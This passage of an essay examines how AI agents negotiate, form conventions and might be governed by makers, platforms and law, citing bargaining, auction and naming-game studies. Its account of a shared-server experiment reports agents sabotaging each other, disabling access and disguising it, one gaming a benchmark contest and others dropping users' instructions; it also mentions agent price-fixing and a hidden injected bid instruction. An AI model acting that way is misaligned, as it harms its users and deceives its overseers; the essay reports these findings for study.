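Real agents may not behave like the ones in these proofs. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiated the quantity and total price of a supply order, alternating offers for up to ten rounds. Both agents knew the costs, the retail price and their profit formulas, but only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low.

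The researchers compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side always makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly from what the other side does. The main comparison used 2,160 negotiations in which each model played against a copy of itself.

| | Agreements | Share of possible gain | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
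| All models | 98.9% | 95.4% | 2.98 |
| Strongest models | 100% | 98.9% | 3.25 |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 |

These results don't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, since here only the buyer had private information and a profitable deal always existed. The agents achieved most of the gain by making and rejecting offers, whereas theory predicts they would settle almost at once. When Liang and Xu reduced the value of a deal for every round of delay, the agents kept only 66 per cent of the possible gain. Liang and Xu treat this figure as a stress test, because a round between language models takes seconds and may cost an owner almost nothing.

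The weakest models broke a more basic assumption. Voluntary participation protects a trader only if its agent rejects offers that would lose it money. The researchers told every agent to do this, yet these models accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for mid-tier models and zero for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models, which a café could run before its agent accepts an offer.

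The division of the gain also depended on who had made the model. Buyers took an average of 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. The equilibrium division depends on how patient each side is, not on who made the model. Both agents received true figures for patience in their instructions, but an owner in a real market might exaggerate her agent's patience to get a better deal. The test therefore assumed that owners report patience honestly.

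Albayaydh and Zhao tested a second-price auction with three bidders whose values were 40, 65 and 90. They ran it 30 times with each of two Llama models from Meta. The bidder with the highest value won every time. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner always bid its value of 90. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the auction's guarantee of honesty does not automatically carry over to language models. The bids were indeed inaccurate, but the auction guarantees only that a bidder can't gain by misstating its value, and these bidders gained nothing, because any bid above 65 wins the item for 65. The same inaccuracy could still hurt them in another auction. A bidder that values the item at 90 but bids 75 would lose to a rival that bids 80, and if it bid 100, it could win and pay 95. An operator who looked only at who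 won would miss this weakness.

In a second task, two agents divided two goods, 100 units of each. Each agent valued a different good twice as much as the other good, so they did best if each took all of its favourite. Splitting both goods evenly yields 75 per cent of the maximum. Agents that reached a deal in free conversation got about 75 or 76 per cent, depending on the model. With a fixed format and a program checking their messages, they got 78 and 83 per cent. The message rules helped, but the agents still missed much of a gain that neither had a reason to refuse. Both models are far behind the best of 2026, and they did not play against each other.

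### What every mechanism takes as given

A designer can improve a mechanism's rules by calculation, but the calculation begins only after someone has settled five matters:

- **Participants.** Someone decides whose gains count and who may refuse. The second-price auction finds the bidder who values the coffee most, but gives no weight to neighbours who will be woken by its delivery at five in the morning.
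- **Rights.** The auction works equally smoothly if the coffee is stolen. Initial ownership can also affect how much trade is possible. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, traces the difficulty to the trader with the least to gain, who is hardest to persuade to take part. When one side owns everything, this is the seller who values it most. When ownership is shared, it may be someone with a middling value. In 1987, Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed that partners with roughly equal shares can often divide an asset efficiently. So once information is private, Coase's conclusion that the assignment of rights doesn't affect efficiency can fail.
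- **Permitted moves.** The rules have to exclude moves such as the hidden instruction to bid 700, and the operator needs some way of noticing them. A proof about bids can't tell her which other messages are legitimate persuasion.
- **Enforcement.** The winner has to pay and the roaster has to hand over the coffee. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), asks why the enforcers themselves would do their job. He notes that Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner agreed with Hobbes about the importance of enforcement, but not about the need for an outside sovereign. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, treats enforcement as part of a larger game, and suggests looking for sets of behaviour that nobody has a reason to leave if they expect the others to stay within them. There may be several such sets, and which one people settle on can depend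 on what they expect of one another.
- **A designer who keeps to the rules.** A roaster that sees the café's sealed bid of 1,000 dollars can invent a rival bid of 999 and collect 99 dollars more than it should. In Albayaydh and Zhao's auction format, each bid carries a digital fingerprint that stops the bidder from changing it later, but the auctioneer sees the amounts before the auction closes and could have an accomplice bid. The roaster could remove its own temptation by making the winner pay its own bid, but the café would then have a reason to bid less than 1,000.

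## Can agents develop shared norms by themselves?

Many human norms, unlike mechanisms, had no designer. For example, the buyers Macaulay interviewed could cancel an order and pay only for the seller's major expenses. This became the norm because buyers kept doing it and sellers kept putting up with it until both sides expected it. Agents that trade often enough might develop norms in the same way, so operators wouldn't have to write them. How likely that is depends mainly on whether an agent can gain by breaking the norm.

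### Choosing the same door

Suppose the roaster's driver arrives before the café opens and can take the sacks to the back door or leave them on the pavement. A café employee has to wait in one of these places. If the driver and the employee choose the same place, each business saves 10 dollars' worth of time.

| | Driver goes to the back door | Driver stops on the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Employee waits at the back door | café 10, roaster 10 | café 0, roaster 0 |
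| Employee waits on the pavement | café 0, roaster 0 | café 10, roaster 10 |

Each wants to do whatever the other does, and neither place is better than the other. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and the American philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention on such games in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis counted a regularity in a group's behaviour as a convention if, whenever a certain situation recurs:

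- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do;
- everyone would feel the same way about some alternative regularity that is incompatible with this one.

The group must also have common knowledge of all this, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

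A convention of this kind needs no prior agreement, so it is a good candidate for explaining language. Bertrand Russell thought it absurd to imagine a "parliament of hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow. Agents could likewise come to share the meanings their agreements depend on without first agreeing on them.

This can work even if the two sides want different conventions. Suppose that meeting on the pavement is worth 20 dollars to the roaster and 10 to the café, and that these values are reversed at the back door. Both conventions are still stable. If each side chooses at random, picking its preferred place two times in three, they meet only four times in nine and gain about 6.67 dollars each on average. If they instead alternate, using the pavement in odd weeks and the back door in even ones, each gains an average of 15 dollars. The calendar, like a traffic light, is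 a signal that both can see. Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, called correlated equilibrium, in 1974.

Lewis expected conventions to become norms, because people who break a convention disappoint those who relied on them to follow it. Margaret Gilbert objected that this is only a tendency, and that rational agents could follow a convention without ever regarding it as a standard. Her objection is less hypothetical for software agents, since two of them could meet at the back door every Monday without either treating a missed meeting as grounds for complaint.

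### Norms that cost something to keep

Paying for coffee is different from choosing a door, because a café that already has the beans would make more money by not paying. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses the term "social norm" for rules that govern situations like this, in which interests conflict but everyone could still gain. As Bicchieri explains in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, such a rule is a social norm in a group if enough of its members meet two conditions:

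- They know that the rule exists and applies to this kind of situation.
- They prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others expect them to follow it too.

For some people, the second condition includes a belief that the others may punish or reward them. Other people feel bound simply because they consider the expectation legitimate.

The table ranks the outcomes of the weekly coffee trade for a roaster that cares only about money and for one that follows a norm of keeping deals.

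| Outcome | Cares only about money | Follows the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Café pays, roaster sends the beans | 2nd | 1st |
| Café pays, roaster sends nothing | 1st | 3rd |
| Neither pays nor sends | 3rd | 2nd |
| Roaster sends the beans, café does not pay | 4th | 4th |

The norm-following roaster wants to perform if the café does, but doesn't want to give its coffee away. If the café has matching preferences, there are two stable outcomes: both perform, or neither does. The norm turns the trade into a coordination game in which both are better off if both perform.

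Two agents may both be willing to keep their deals and still fail to trade, because each expects the other to cheat. Bicchieri therefore distinguishes a norm that exists in a group from one that the group follows. People usually form their expectations by watching others over a long time. Two agents that have just met haven't had that chance, so they need another source of confidence, such as a public record of past deals.

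Bicchieri treats preferences as dispositions that a person may never have thought about, which makes it less odd to attribute them to a language model. To find out whether someone's honesty is conditional, she suggests asking whether he would still tell the truth if he knew that people systematically lie. An operator could run that test on an agent by placing it among liars. If it starts lying too, its honesty in a friendly market is a poor guide to how it will behave in a hostile one. If it stays honest, it is more reliable, but dishonest traders can take advantage of it.

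People can also avoid a norm without breaking it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report that the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody would offer help they would have to repay. Similarly, an agent required to disclose mould could avoid testing for it, and this would not appear in a record of broken promises.

### Punishing the same things

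Traders can uphold a costly norm by refusing to deal with those who break it, but they have to do it together. Suppose the roaster sells to ten cafés, earns 80 dollars a week from each, and can make an extra 300 dollars by putting cheaper beans in one order. If four cafés respond by buying elsewhere for a week, the roaster loses 320 dollars, which is more than it gained.

Now suppose that all ten cafés hear about the beans and are willing to punish cheating, but only three consider the substitution cheating. The other seven regard it as normal practice. A boycott by the three costs the roaster 240 dollars, so the roaster still makes 60 dollars from the substitution. Each of the three also gives up its own 50-dollar gain from that week's order, and may not boycott next time.

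In *What is Law?*, Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast use a formal model to show that collective punishment can deter wrongdoing without any central enforcer, provided that an institution supplies "a common logic" for classifying behaviour as wrongful or not. Their *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) describes the penalties that ordinary citizens can impose, such as withdrawing cooperation or damaging a wrongdoer's reputation.

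Hadfield and Weingast argue that this also explains features of law such as its generality and stability. For example, a café has more reason to join a boycott on another café's behalf if the same classification will protect it next month.

*Normative Modules* (2024) applies the theory to agents built on language models. It argues that when third parties are willing to punish, a cooperation problem becomes a coordination problem, because the agents mainly need to know which behaviour to punish.

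Agents may not think of punishing one another, however. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that agents reached by deliberation with rules produced by an evolutionary process. One environment let an agent spend a token to take three units of wealth from another. In 30 deliberation runs across three environments, the agents never proposed a rule to punish one another at their own expense, although the evolutionary process did produce one. The agents often wrote about "penalties", but they always meant deductions made by an overseer or by the simulation itself, and such rules have no effect in a market without an overseer.

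### Norms as software

Computer scientists who study normative multi-agent systems have built such overseers. They distinguish between making violations impossible, which they call regimentation, and detecting and punishing them afterwards. A payment system that enforces the café's limit by refusing to spend more than 1,000 dollars is an example of regimentation. The program that fined firms for signs of collusion is an example of the second approach, since the firms could still collude.

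Regimentation works even against an agent that ignores every threat, but it can block only what the software recognises. It also prevents an agent from breaking a rule even when it has a good reason to. For example, a driver who finds the back door on fire should leave the sacks on the pavement, and a system that punishes violations afterwards can excuse him.

An electronic institution is a platform that prevents agents from breaking the rules throughout a sequence of dealings. Researchers in Barcelona developed the idea in the 1990s, modeling it on the fish market in the Catalan town of Blanes. They divided the market into scenes, such as admission, the auction and settlement, and specified who may say what in each. A buyer can't bid until it has been admitted. A program attached to each agent passes on only messages allowed in the current scene. This works better for a fish auction, where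 a bid is a number, than for bargaining in free text.

For deals that agents keep or break after the talking is over, Munindar Singh, the co-author of the study on extracting norms from contracts, developed a way of recording who owes what to whom. He calls the record a social commitment. The coffee order would look like this:

*C*(roaster, café, café pays 800 dollars, roaster delivers 40 kilograms on Monday)

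A commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and an outcome the debtor must bring about once the condition is met. Suppose a roaster commits to deliver to a café by Monday if the café pays. Once the café pays, the roaster owes the delivery unconditionally. The roaster discharges the commitment by delivering on time and violates it if Monday passes without a delivery. The café can release the roaster or assign its claim to a hotel, and the roaster can delegate the delivery to another firm. A platform can follow each step from messages and events without guessing what an agent intended.

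Singh's fuller version adds a context, the organisation whose rules govern the commitment and settle matters such as whether the roaster may cancel. The record can therefore refer to background norms, but somebody still has to supply them. It also leaves out a café customer unless someone makes a commitment to her.

Even a little regimentation can help. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users whose agents shared resources such as a budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Naming a leader and clearly stating priorities helped agents share a budget. For food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning the task did. The agents could have adopted that rule themselves,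 but it worked because the software prevented them from breaking it.

### How agents settle on a letter

The best evidence that language models can form conventions unaided comes from a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), published in *Science Advances* in 2025. A program repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random, and each named a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see only its own last five encounters, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

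The agents nevertheless all settled on a single letter with each of the four models tested. Three of the models took no more than about 15 rounds, while Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached consensus.

The process favoured some letters over others. In a version with only Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 started out choosing each about equally often. They almost always repeated their first choice if it succeeded and switched if it failed. But an agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. These differences accumulated until M became the favourite. Testing the agents individually before they played would have revealed no preference.

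Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. In experiments with people, such a committed minority has overturned a convention once it made up about 25 per cent of the group. Among language models, the share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. The 2 per cent figure was one agent in a population of 48. With Llama 3.1, the group could abandon its weaker letter even without a committed minority.

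A roaster that wanted "delivered" to mean "left on the pavement" could try the same method. It could send many agents into a market, under several names if necessary, and have them all use the word that way. Other agents might adopt the meaning just to avoid misunderstandings.

A consumer group couldn't spread honesty so easily. The stubborn agents in the naming game succeeded because the other agents lost points for failing to match them. An agent that cheats a stubbornly honest one gains by it, so the honest agent's example gives it no reason to change.

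The agents in each group were also copies of one model, and all the models are much less capable than those of 2026. Similarity helps agents agree on a letter, but it causes trouble when they need to do different things. For example, if two agents lose their connection and both call back at once, neither gets through. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on the same game independently gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In another, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all stopped cooperating at the same moment.

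### Learning the rules by watching

A new agent doesn't have to help create a market's norms if it can learn them from the traders already there. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the coffee trade has a norm of delivering to the back door. Suppose also that 99 per cent of drivers would go there if the norm existed, and half would if it didn't. After seeing five drivers in a row go to the back door, the agent should raise its estimate to about 62 per cent, and after ten, to about 98 per cent. These estimates come from Bayes' rule, which adjusts a belief according to how well each possibility predicts the evidence.

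*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) tested whether agents can learn norms by watching others in a simulated orchard beside a river. The agents did not use language models. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including one against taking apples from another's territory and one requiring cleaners to clean the river when it got too dirty. A newcomer watched them and considered 68 possible norms. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods based on trial and error had needed millions.

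It also learned many norms that didn't exist. By the end, it had found 83 per cent of the real norms on average, but only about a third of the norms it believed in were real. For instance, it concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, because it had never seen anyone do so. But the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. A new trader could make the same mistake about the back door if scaffolding happened to block the pavement during all ten deliveries.

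Conversely, the newcomer doubted a real duty that was hard to fulfil. Farmers were supposed to pay their cleaners in apples, but had to chase the cleaners to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer thought it only 40 per cent likely that this duty existed.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced old agents with new ones over several generations. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. The duties died out even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because agents had fewer chances to see anyone perform them. In a market whose agents last for only one task, prohibitions might similarly survive while duties disappear.

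In a final test, three agents started without norms and converged on some because each assumed that the others were already following shared rules. Many of these norms served no purpose. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) explores the idea that pointless rules may still be useful as practice, since they give agents more chances to see who obeys and who punishes. But the orchard agents needed no punishment, because their designers had made them want to comply. The experiment therefore shows how agents can learn what the norms are, but it doesn't explain why a profit-seeking trader would obey them.

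Language models start with much more knowledge of human norms than the newcomer in the orchard had. This should speed up their learning, but it could also make them too confident. An agent that knows contract law well may not look for a local custom that departs from it.

### Three agents and one server

Anthropic tested what happens when agents have conflicting tasks and no norm to settle the conflict. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model and watched each run for up to four hours.

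With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own. They disabled one another's access and programs, and some disguised what they had done.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a way to stop. The rest never reached a settlement. Runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98 per cent of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

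In many of the successful runs, an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. The agents then apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. So at least one model could nearly always make peace without an existing norm.

The 98 per cent figure covers only how the runs ended and leaves out the damage done before then. In some of the Mythos runs, one agent won by force before the agents reversed the result and made a truce. In most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, the agents reached a settlement within two hours, but two hours of sabotage would be expensive on a server that handles real orders. The results also may not carry over to agents from different companies or with fewer permissions, because Anthropic tested copies of its own models and gave them broad control of the machine.

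A simple convention could have prevented much of this. The economist Robert Sugden describes one for disputes over property, in which whoever already has the thing defends it and the other side gives way. It is arbitrary, but it avoids a fight whenever both sides can see who has the thing. The three agents couldn't have applied it at first, because they didn't know anyone else was there. An operator could have told them, or given only one agent at a time permission to change the server.

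In several runs, Mythos 5 agents invented their own procedure, a contest to see which programming language made the program run best. The agent that had been assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and dropped their users' instructions. The contest ended the conflict, but the users had never agreed to let it decide whose instructions would be followed.

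### Norms that suit only the traders

Bicchieri warns that many norms are not socially beneficial and that they are hard to remove once established. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, some norms persist even though they are inefficient and widely unpopular. One reason is that people may mistake others' compliance for approval. In Bicchieri's example, most women in a community dislike wearing a veil, but each wears one because she thinks the others believe in it.

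A norm can also harm other people even if everyone who follows it likes it. Suppose the two coffee stalls have come to charge 7 dollars a bag without discussing it, much as Anthropic's pricing agents matched prices through a public board. Each stall knows the price, expects the other to charge it, and believes that the other expects it to do the same and will start a price war if it doesn't. The 7-dollar price then meets Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm.

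Their customers expect something different, but they aren't in the group whose expectations sustain the norm. They also can't punish the stalls by switching from one to the other, since both charge the same. If a third stall opens and its agent learns the local rules by watching, it will see that nobody sells below 7 dollars and may conclude that selling for less is forbidden.

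## Who should set the norms for agents of different makers?

If someone told the third coffee stall's agent that it may undercut its rivals, it would not have to guess the rules from their prices. That permission could come from the model maker's training, the marketplace's terms, an industry standard or a law. But if the stalls' agents come from different companies, each may follow rules that the others have never seen.

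### Two codes of bargaining

Suppose one maker trains its agents to state their owners' limits truthfully. Another maker regards such statements as opening moves, so its agents routinely exaggerate by 100 dollars. The large coffee order is again worth 1,000 dollars to the café and costs the roaster 600, and the agents set the price halfway between the limits they state.

| Price of the order | Roaster's agent is candid (600) | Roaster's agent exaggerates (700) |
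|---|---|---|
| Café's agent is candid (1,000) | 800 | 850 |
| Café's agent exaggerates (900) | 750 | 800 |

The price is 800 dollars if both agents follow the same code, whichever code it is, but if the codes differ, the candid side loses 50 dollars, although neither agent has broken its own maker's rules. The café's agent could correct for the exaggeration if it knew about it, but it can't see how the other company trained its model.

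A shared message format doesn't help. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and is technically authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. The Agent2Agent protocol would also transmit an exaggerated figure just as it would a true one. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin gives a more everyday example, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic arrange a lunch for two people who like different food. One agent has to give way on the restaurant, and one has to put down its user's credit card for the deposit.

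The table compares the bodies that could give both agents the same answer.

| | Who decides | Whom it binds | How it finds breaches | What it can do about them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the model | The company | Agents that run on its models | Tests before release, monitoring | Retrain the model, cut off a customer |
| Platform | The operator | Everyone who trades there | Logs and automatic checks | Block a message, cancel a deal, expel a trader |
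| Industry standard | The companies that draft it | Those that adopt it | Programs that verify signatures and formats | Reject the transaction |
| Public law | Legislatures and courts | Everyone within its reach | Regulators and lawsuits, mostly afterwards | Award damages, impose fines, refuse to enforce a contract |

### What a maker can decide

Anthropic is working on what it calls "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. According to NDTV Profit's summary of an October 2026 Financial Times report, the company has asked law firms how lawyers represent a client while still respecting a fair outcome. The report relies on unnamed people who know the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment, so it is unclear how far the work has got.

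The company is considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, note that the law sometimes obliges a human agent to ask the principal for clarification. Suppose the roaster runs out of espresso beans and offers a darker roast at the same price. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the café's owner would object, and a wrong guess would cost her 60 dollars, then asking first saves her 12 dollars on average. That justifies a text message but perhaps not a phone call at five in the morning. The roaster's agent also has to know what the pause means. If it treats "agreed, subject to my owner's approval" as a deal and the café's agent does not, the roaster's agent will turn away its other buyer too early.

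Another question is how wary an agent should be of its counterpart without becoming "paranoid", a word Realtid quotes from one source. A small difference in wariness can decide whether an agent trades. If the café pays 800 dollars in advance for beans worth 850 to it, it gains 50 dollars from an honest roaster and loses 800 to a dishonest one. It should buy only if it puts the chance of dishonesty below 50/850, or about 6 per cent, so an agent that estimates 5 per cent will trade and one that estimates 7 per cent will refuse. One agent's caution may also look to another like a sign of bad intent, which could make both more suspicious.

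Lawyers are an imperfect model for agents of different makers. Two opposing lawyers usually answer to the same or similar professional rules, even when they work for rival firms, but a code written by Anthropic would bind only the agents that run on its models. If it required candour, those agents would lose 50 dollars an order to agents that exaggerate, and their users might switch to another maker. This pressure may be weak at first, since *Used Car Salesbots?* found that misleading claims gained agents little until a model was trained to earn profit. Still, a maker with stricter norms than its rivals would do better if its agents could recognise one another, or if the rivals adopted the same norms.

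Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents might need something like a stockbroker's licence, which could help with recognition. But American brokers pass an exam that their employers don't mark, and their regulator can bar them from the trade. A maker that examined its own agents would have a reason to pass them. In a summary of a paper by Chan and colleagues on infrastructure for agents, Gilbert + Tobin compare the independent certificates that agents would need to the energy ratings on washing machines.

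A certificate would also go out of date faster than a broker's licence, because a maker can update a model overnight and an owner can rewrite its instructions in a minute. A test of haggling would miss what may be the larger weakness, which is that agents lack information about the people they represent. In Project Swap, Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly for this reason, rather than because the agents traded badly.

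### What a signed mandate proves

According to the Financial Times's sources, Anthropic has also explored a document in which the user confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Realtid likens the document to a power of attorney. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* compares it to the mandate in the French Civil Code, which has barred representatives from exceeding their powers since 1804.

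A published standard, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), already does part of this for payments. Google launched it in 2025 with a group of payment and technology companies. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats an agent built on a language model as a potential attacker and surrounds it with ordinary programs that check signatures. If the café's owner won't be there to approve the final order, the process runs as follows.

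1. Her agent drafts an open mandate with limits, such as what it may buy and how much it may spend.
2. She reads and signs the mandate on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. The mandate includes a key that lets others verify the agent's own signature later.
3. The agent settles an order with the roaster, which signs a record of it.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate tied to that record by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. If anyone altered the record, the code would no longer match.
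5. The roaster's program checks the order against the owner's limits, and the payment provider checks a linked mandate for the payment. Both sides of the transaction produce receipts.

If the café later denies placing the order, these documents are evidence of what the owner authorised and what each side accepted. They would reveal an order for 900 dollars when her limit was 850, but not a hidden instruction that made her agent pay 849, which is within the limit. They also can't show whether the roaster lied about the roast date. AP2 does not cover dispute resolution or delegation from one agent to another, although the mouldy beans reached the café through a chain of such delegations.

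The process also depends on the owner reading what she signs. Her agent drafts the mandate, and if she is in a hurry, she may approve much looser limits than she meant to. The agent must disclose only the limits that a check requires, but if the roaster has to check the price limit, it will learn what that limit is. It learns this too late to affect the current order, but the information could affect next Monday's.

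A document that also listed the rules of conduct for the café's agent would show the roaster that the agent is instructed to be candid, but it would not prove that the agent obeys.

### Rules set by the platform

A platform can apply its rules to agents from any maker. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises services to check who sent an agent and whether the user's permission covers the exact action it requests. The service should then apply its own limits, such as capping spending or asking the user again before any irreversible action. It needs these limits even if its signature checks are perfect, because some agents work through their user's own browser and may look exactly like the user.

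A platform could also undo a deal after an agent malfunctions. According to Gilbert + Tobin, Chan and colleagues warn that easy reversals would give owners less reason to supervise their agents and developers less reason to build in safeguards. They suggest offering reversals only to users who pay an insurance premium or part of the cost.

But a platform's interests may differ from those of the people its rules should protect. Suppose the operator of the coffee market takes 10 per cent of sales. When the two stalls compete, they sell ten bags a day at 2 dollars each, and the operator earns 2 dollars. When they form a cartel, they sell five bags a day at 7 dollars each, and the operator earns 3.50, so it has a reason not to look hard for cartels.

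Some designers would let the agents pick the rules themselves. *Agent TCP/IP* (Muttoni and Zhao, 2025) describes a protocol for licensing data and creative work in which the agents fill in the governing law and the dispute procedure, just as they fill in the price. Muttoni and Zhao write for the Story Foundation, whose blockchain would record the licences. They claim that the legal wording attached to each licence creates "legal personhood for agents", but two agents can't make themselves legal persons by agreeing that they are. The agents' choice of law has effect only because some legal system already lets parties choose, and it can't remove every mandatory rule. For example, two stalls in Lyon could not escape the European ban on cartels by choosing the law of a country that doesn't ban them.

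### Building law into agents

Kolt and colleagues survey research on designing AI systems that follow the law themselves, a field they call legal alignment. It complements regulation, which places duties on companies, and doesn't require treating agents as legal persons. One approach is for an agent to do what the law would require of a human in its place. Designers can also use judges' methods of interpretation for cases an agent's instructions don't cover, or copy legal structures such as a representative's duty of loyalty.

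The first approach might have stopped Claude Opus 4.8's cartel, because a legally aligned agent would have checked whether a human shopkeeper could lawfully fix prices, not only whether the simulation's rules forbade it.

Kolt and colleagues base their case mainly on legitimacy. Democracies make law through public procedures that citizens can influence and contest, while companies write the principles for their models with little outside scrutiny. Anthropic's original constitution for Claude, for instance, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

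It may be hard to tell which law an agent should follow. Suppose a café in Detroit buys from a roaster in Canada, through agents that run on servers in Ireland. Kolt and colleagues say the choice of jurisdiction could depend on where the servers, the developer, the user or the people affected are, among other things, and they leave open who should make that choice. The law also permits some conduct that a strict maker would forbid, such as many bluffs about an owner's limit. Kolt and colleagues therefore describe legal alignment as a "lower bound" that other norms can supplement.

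Blycha and colleagues propose a system for applying the law to agents as they act. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a registry would tie each agent to at least one identified person or firm. Each agent would also be subject to a "smart legal instrument", a legal document cryptographically linked to it. Software would check the agent's actions against this document, which could incorporate the legislation and court decisions in force at the time of each act. A café that dealt only with registered agents would know which person or firm was tied to the roaster's agent. It would still be harder to decide whether a particular claim amounts to fraud, because that takes judgment about meaning and circumstances. The proposal is largely untested. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions, and they acknowledge that participants outside the framework are one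 of its limits.

Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, first published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and access to tools, and to specify when a person must approve its actions. This guidance helps the café and the roaster supervise their own agents, but it doesn't establish which of two codes on bluffing the agents should follow.

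If nobody settles these matters beforehand, courts will have to do it case by case. *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce* (Vaughn, 2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, gave this warning in a 2026 paper. One concern is ratification, by which a firm becomes bound to an unauthorised deal it later accepts. A café that sells half of the 400 kilograms before it complains may have ratified the order. The association reportedly also expects class actions over a single error repeated across millions of purchases. Vaughn is billed as a "Forkast mind", apparently an AI writer, so the details may be wrong. The association also has a commercial interest, since it already offers an AI arbitrator.

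### One code or several

Strangers' agents can predict each other more easily if they all follow one code of conduct. If ten makers each wrote their own, codes might clash between any of 45 pairs of makers. A large firm could study all ten codes and exploit the differences, but a small café could not.

Rival codes, on the other hand, let people see which works better. Bluffing can prevent good trades, so if one marketplace required candour and another allowed exaggeration, traders could compare how many deals were made in each. If every marketplace allowed exaggeration, people might not notice the lost sales until every agent relied on the others following the same bad convention.

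People also disagree about what counts as good manners in bargaining. Gilbert + Tobin give the example of someone who accepts a friend's choice of restaurant because the friend is older or has had a hard time lately. They worry that agents without such softer rules could produce "a more uniform, sharper-edged social culture". A single code written by a few companies could have that effect even if each of its rules seemed reasonable.

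Countries with different laws have long had rules for deciding which law governs a dispute, and agents could have similar rules. Each agent could declare its code before bargaining, so that the café's agent would know to subtract 100 dollars from the roaster's stated cost. The price would return to 800 dollars without either maker changing its code. All agents would need the same rules for declaring a code and resolving clashes, but not the same rules about bluffing.

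Letting two traders choose their own rules works only for matters that concern just the two of them. If they could also choose the rules that protect outsiders, they would choose whichever code allowed cartels. Shipowners have long registered ships in countries with light regulation. In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities responded by agreeing to inspect foreign ships in their ports, whatever their flag. A marketplace could likewise let agents declare their own conventions on bluffing while banning cartels for all of them.

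### Authority over people who are not customers

Anthropic's customers accept its terms when they use its models, but a coffee roaster whose agent runs on another company's model has not accepted those terms, and neither have the people who drink its coffee.

A maker can require its own agents to be candid without having authority over the people they deal with, because the rule restricts only its own side. It begins to govern other people when its agents refuse to deal with anyone who breaks its code or insist on its idea of a fair price. How much this matters depends on the maker's market share. If a maker supplies 40 per cent of agents and agents pair at random, at least one of its agents takes part in 64 per cent of deals (1 − 0.6²).

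A defender of the maker could reply that the roaster consents by choosing to trade with those agents. Hume rejected a similar argument about governments in *Of the Original Contract*. He compared a poor man who stays in his country to someone carried aboard a ship asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. A roaster that can avoid a maker's code only by giving up 40 per cent of its buyers has a less drastic way out, but its consent is still weak. The café's customers have not consented even weakly, because they don't know which model ordered the beans.

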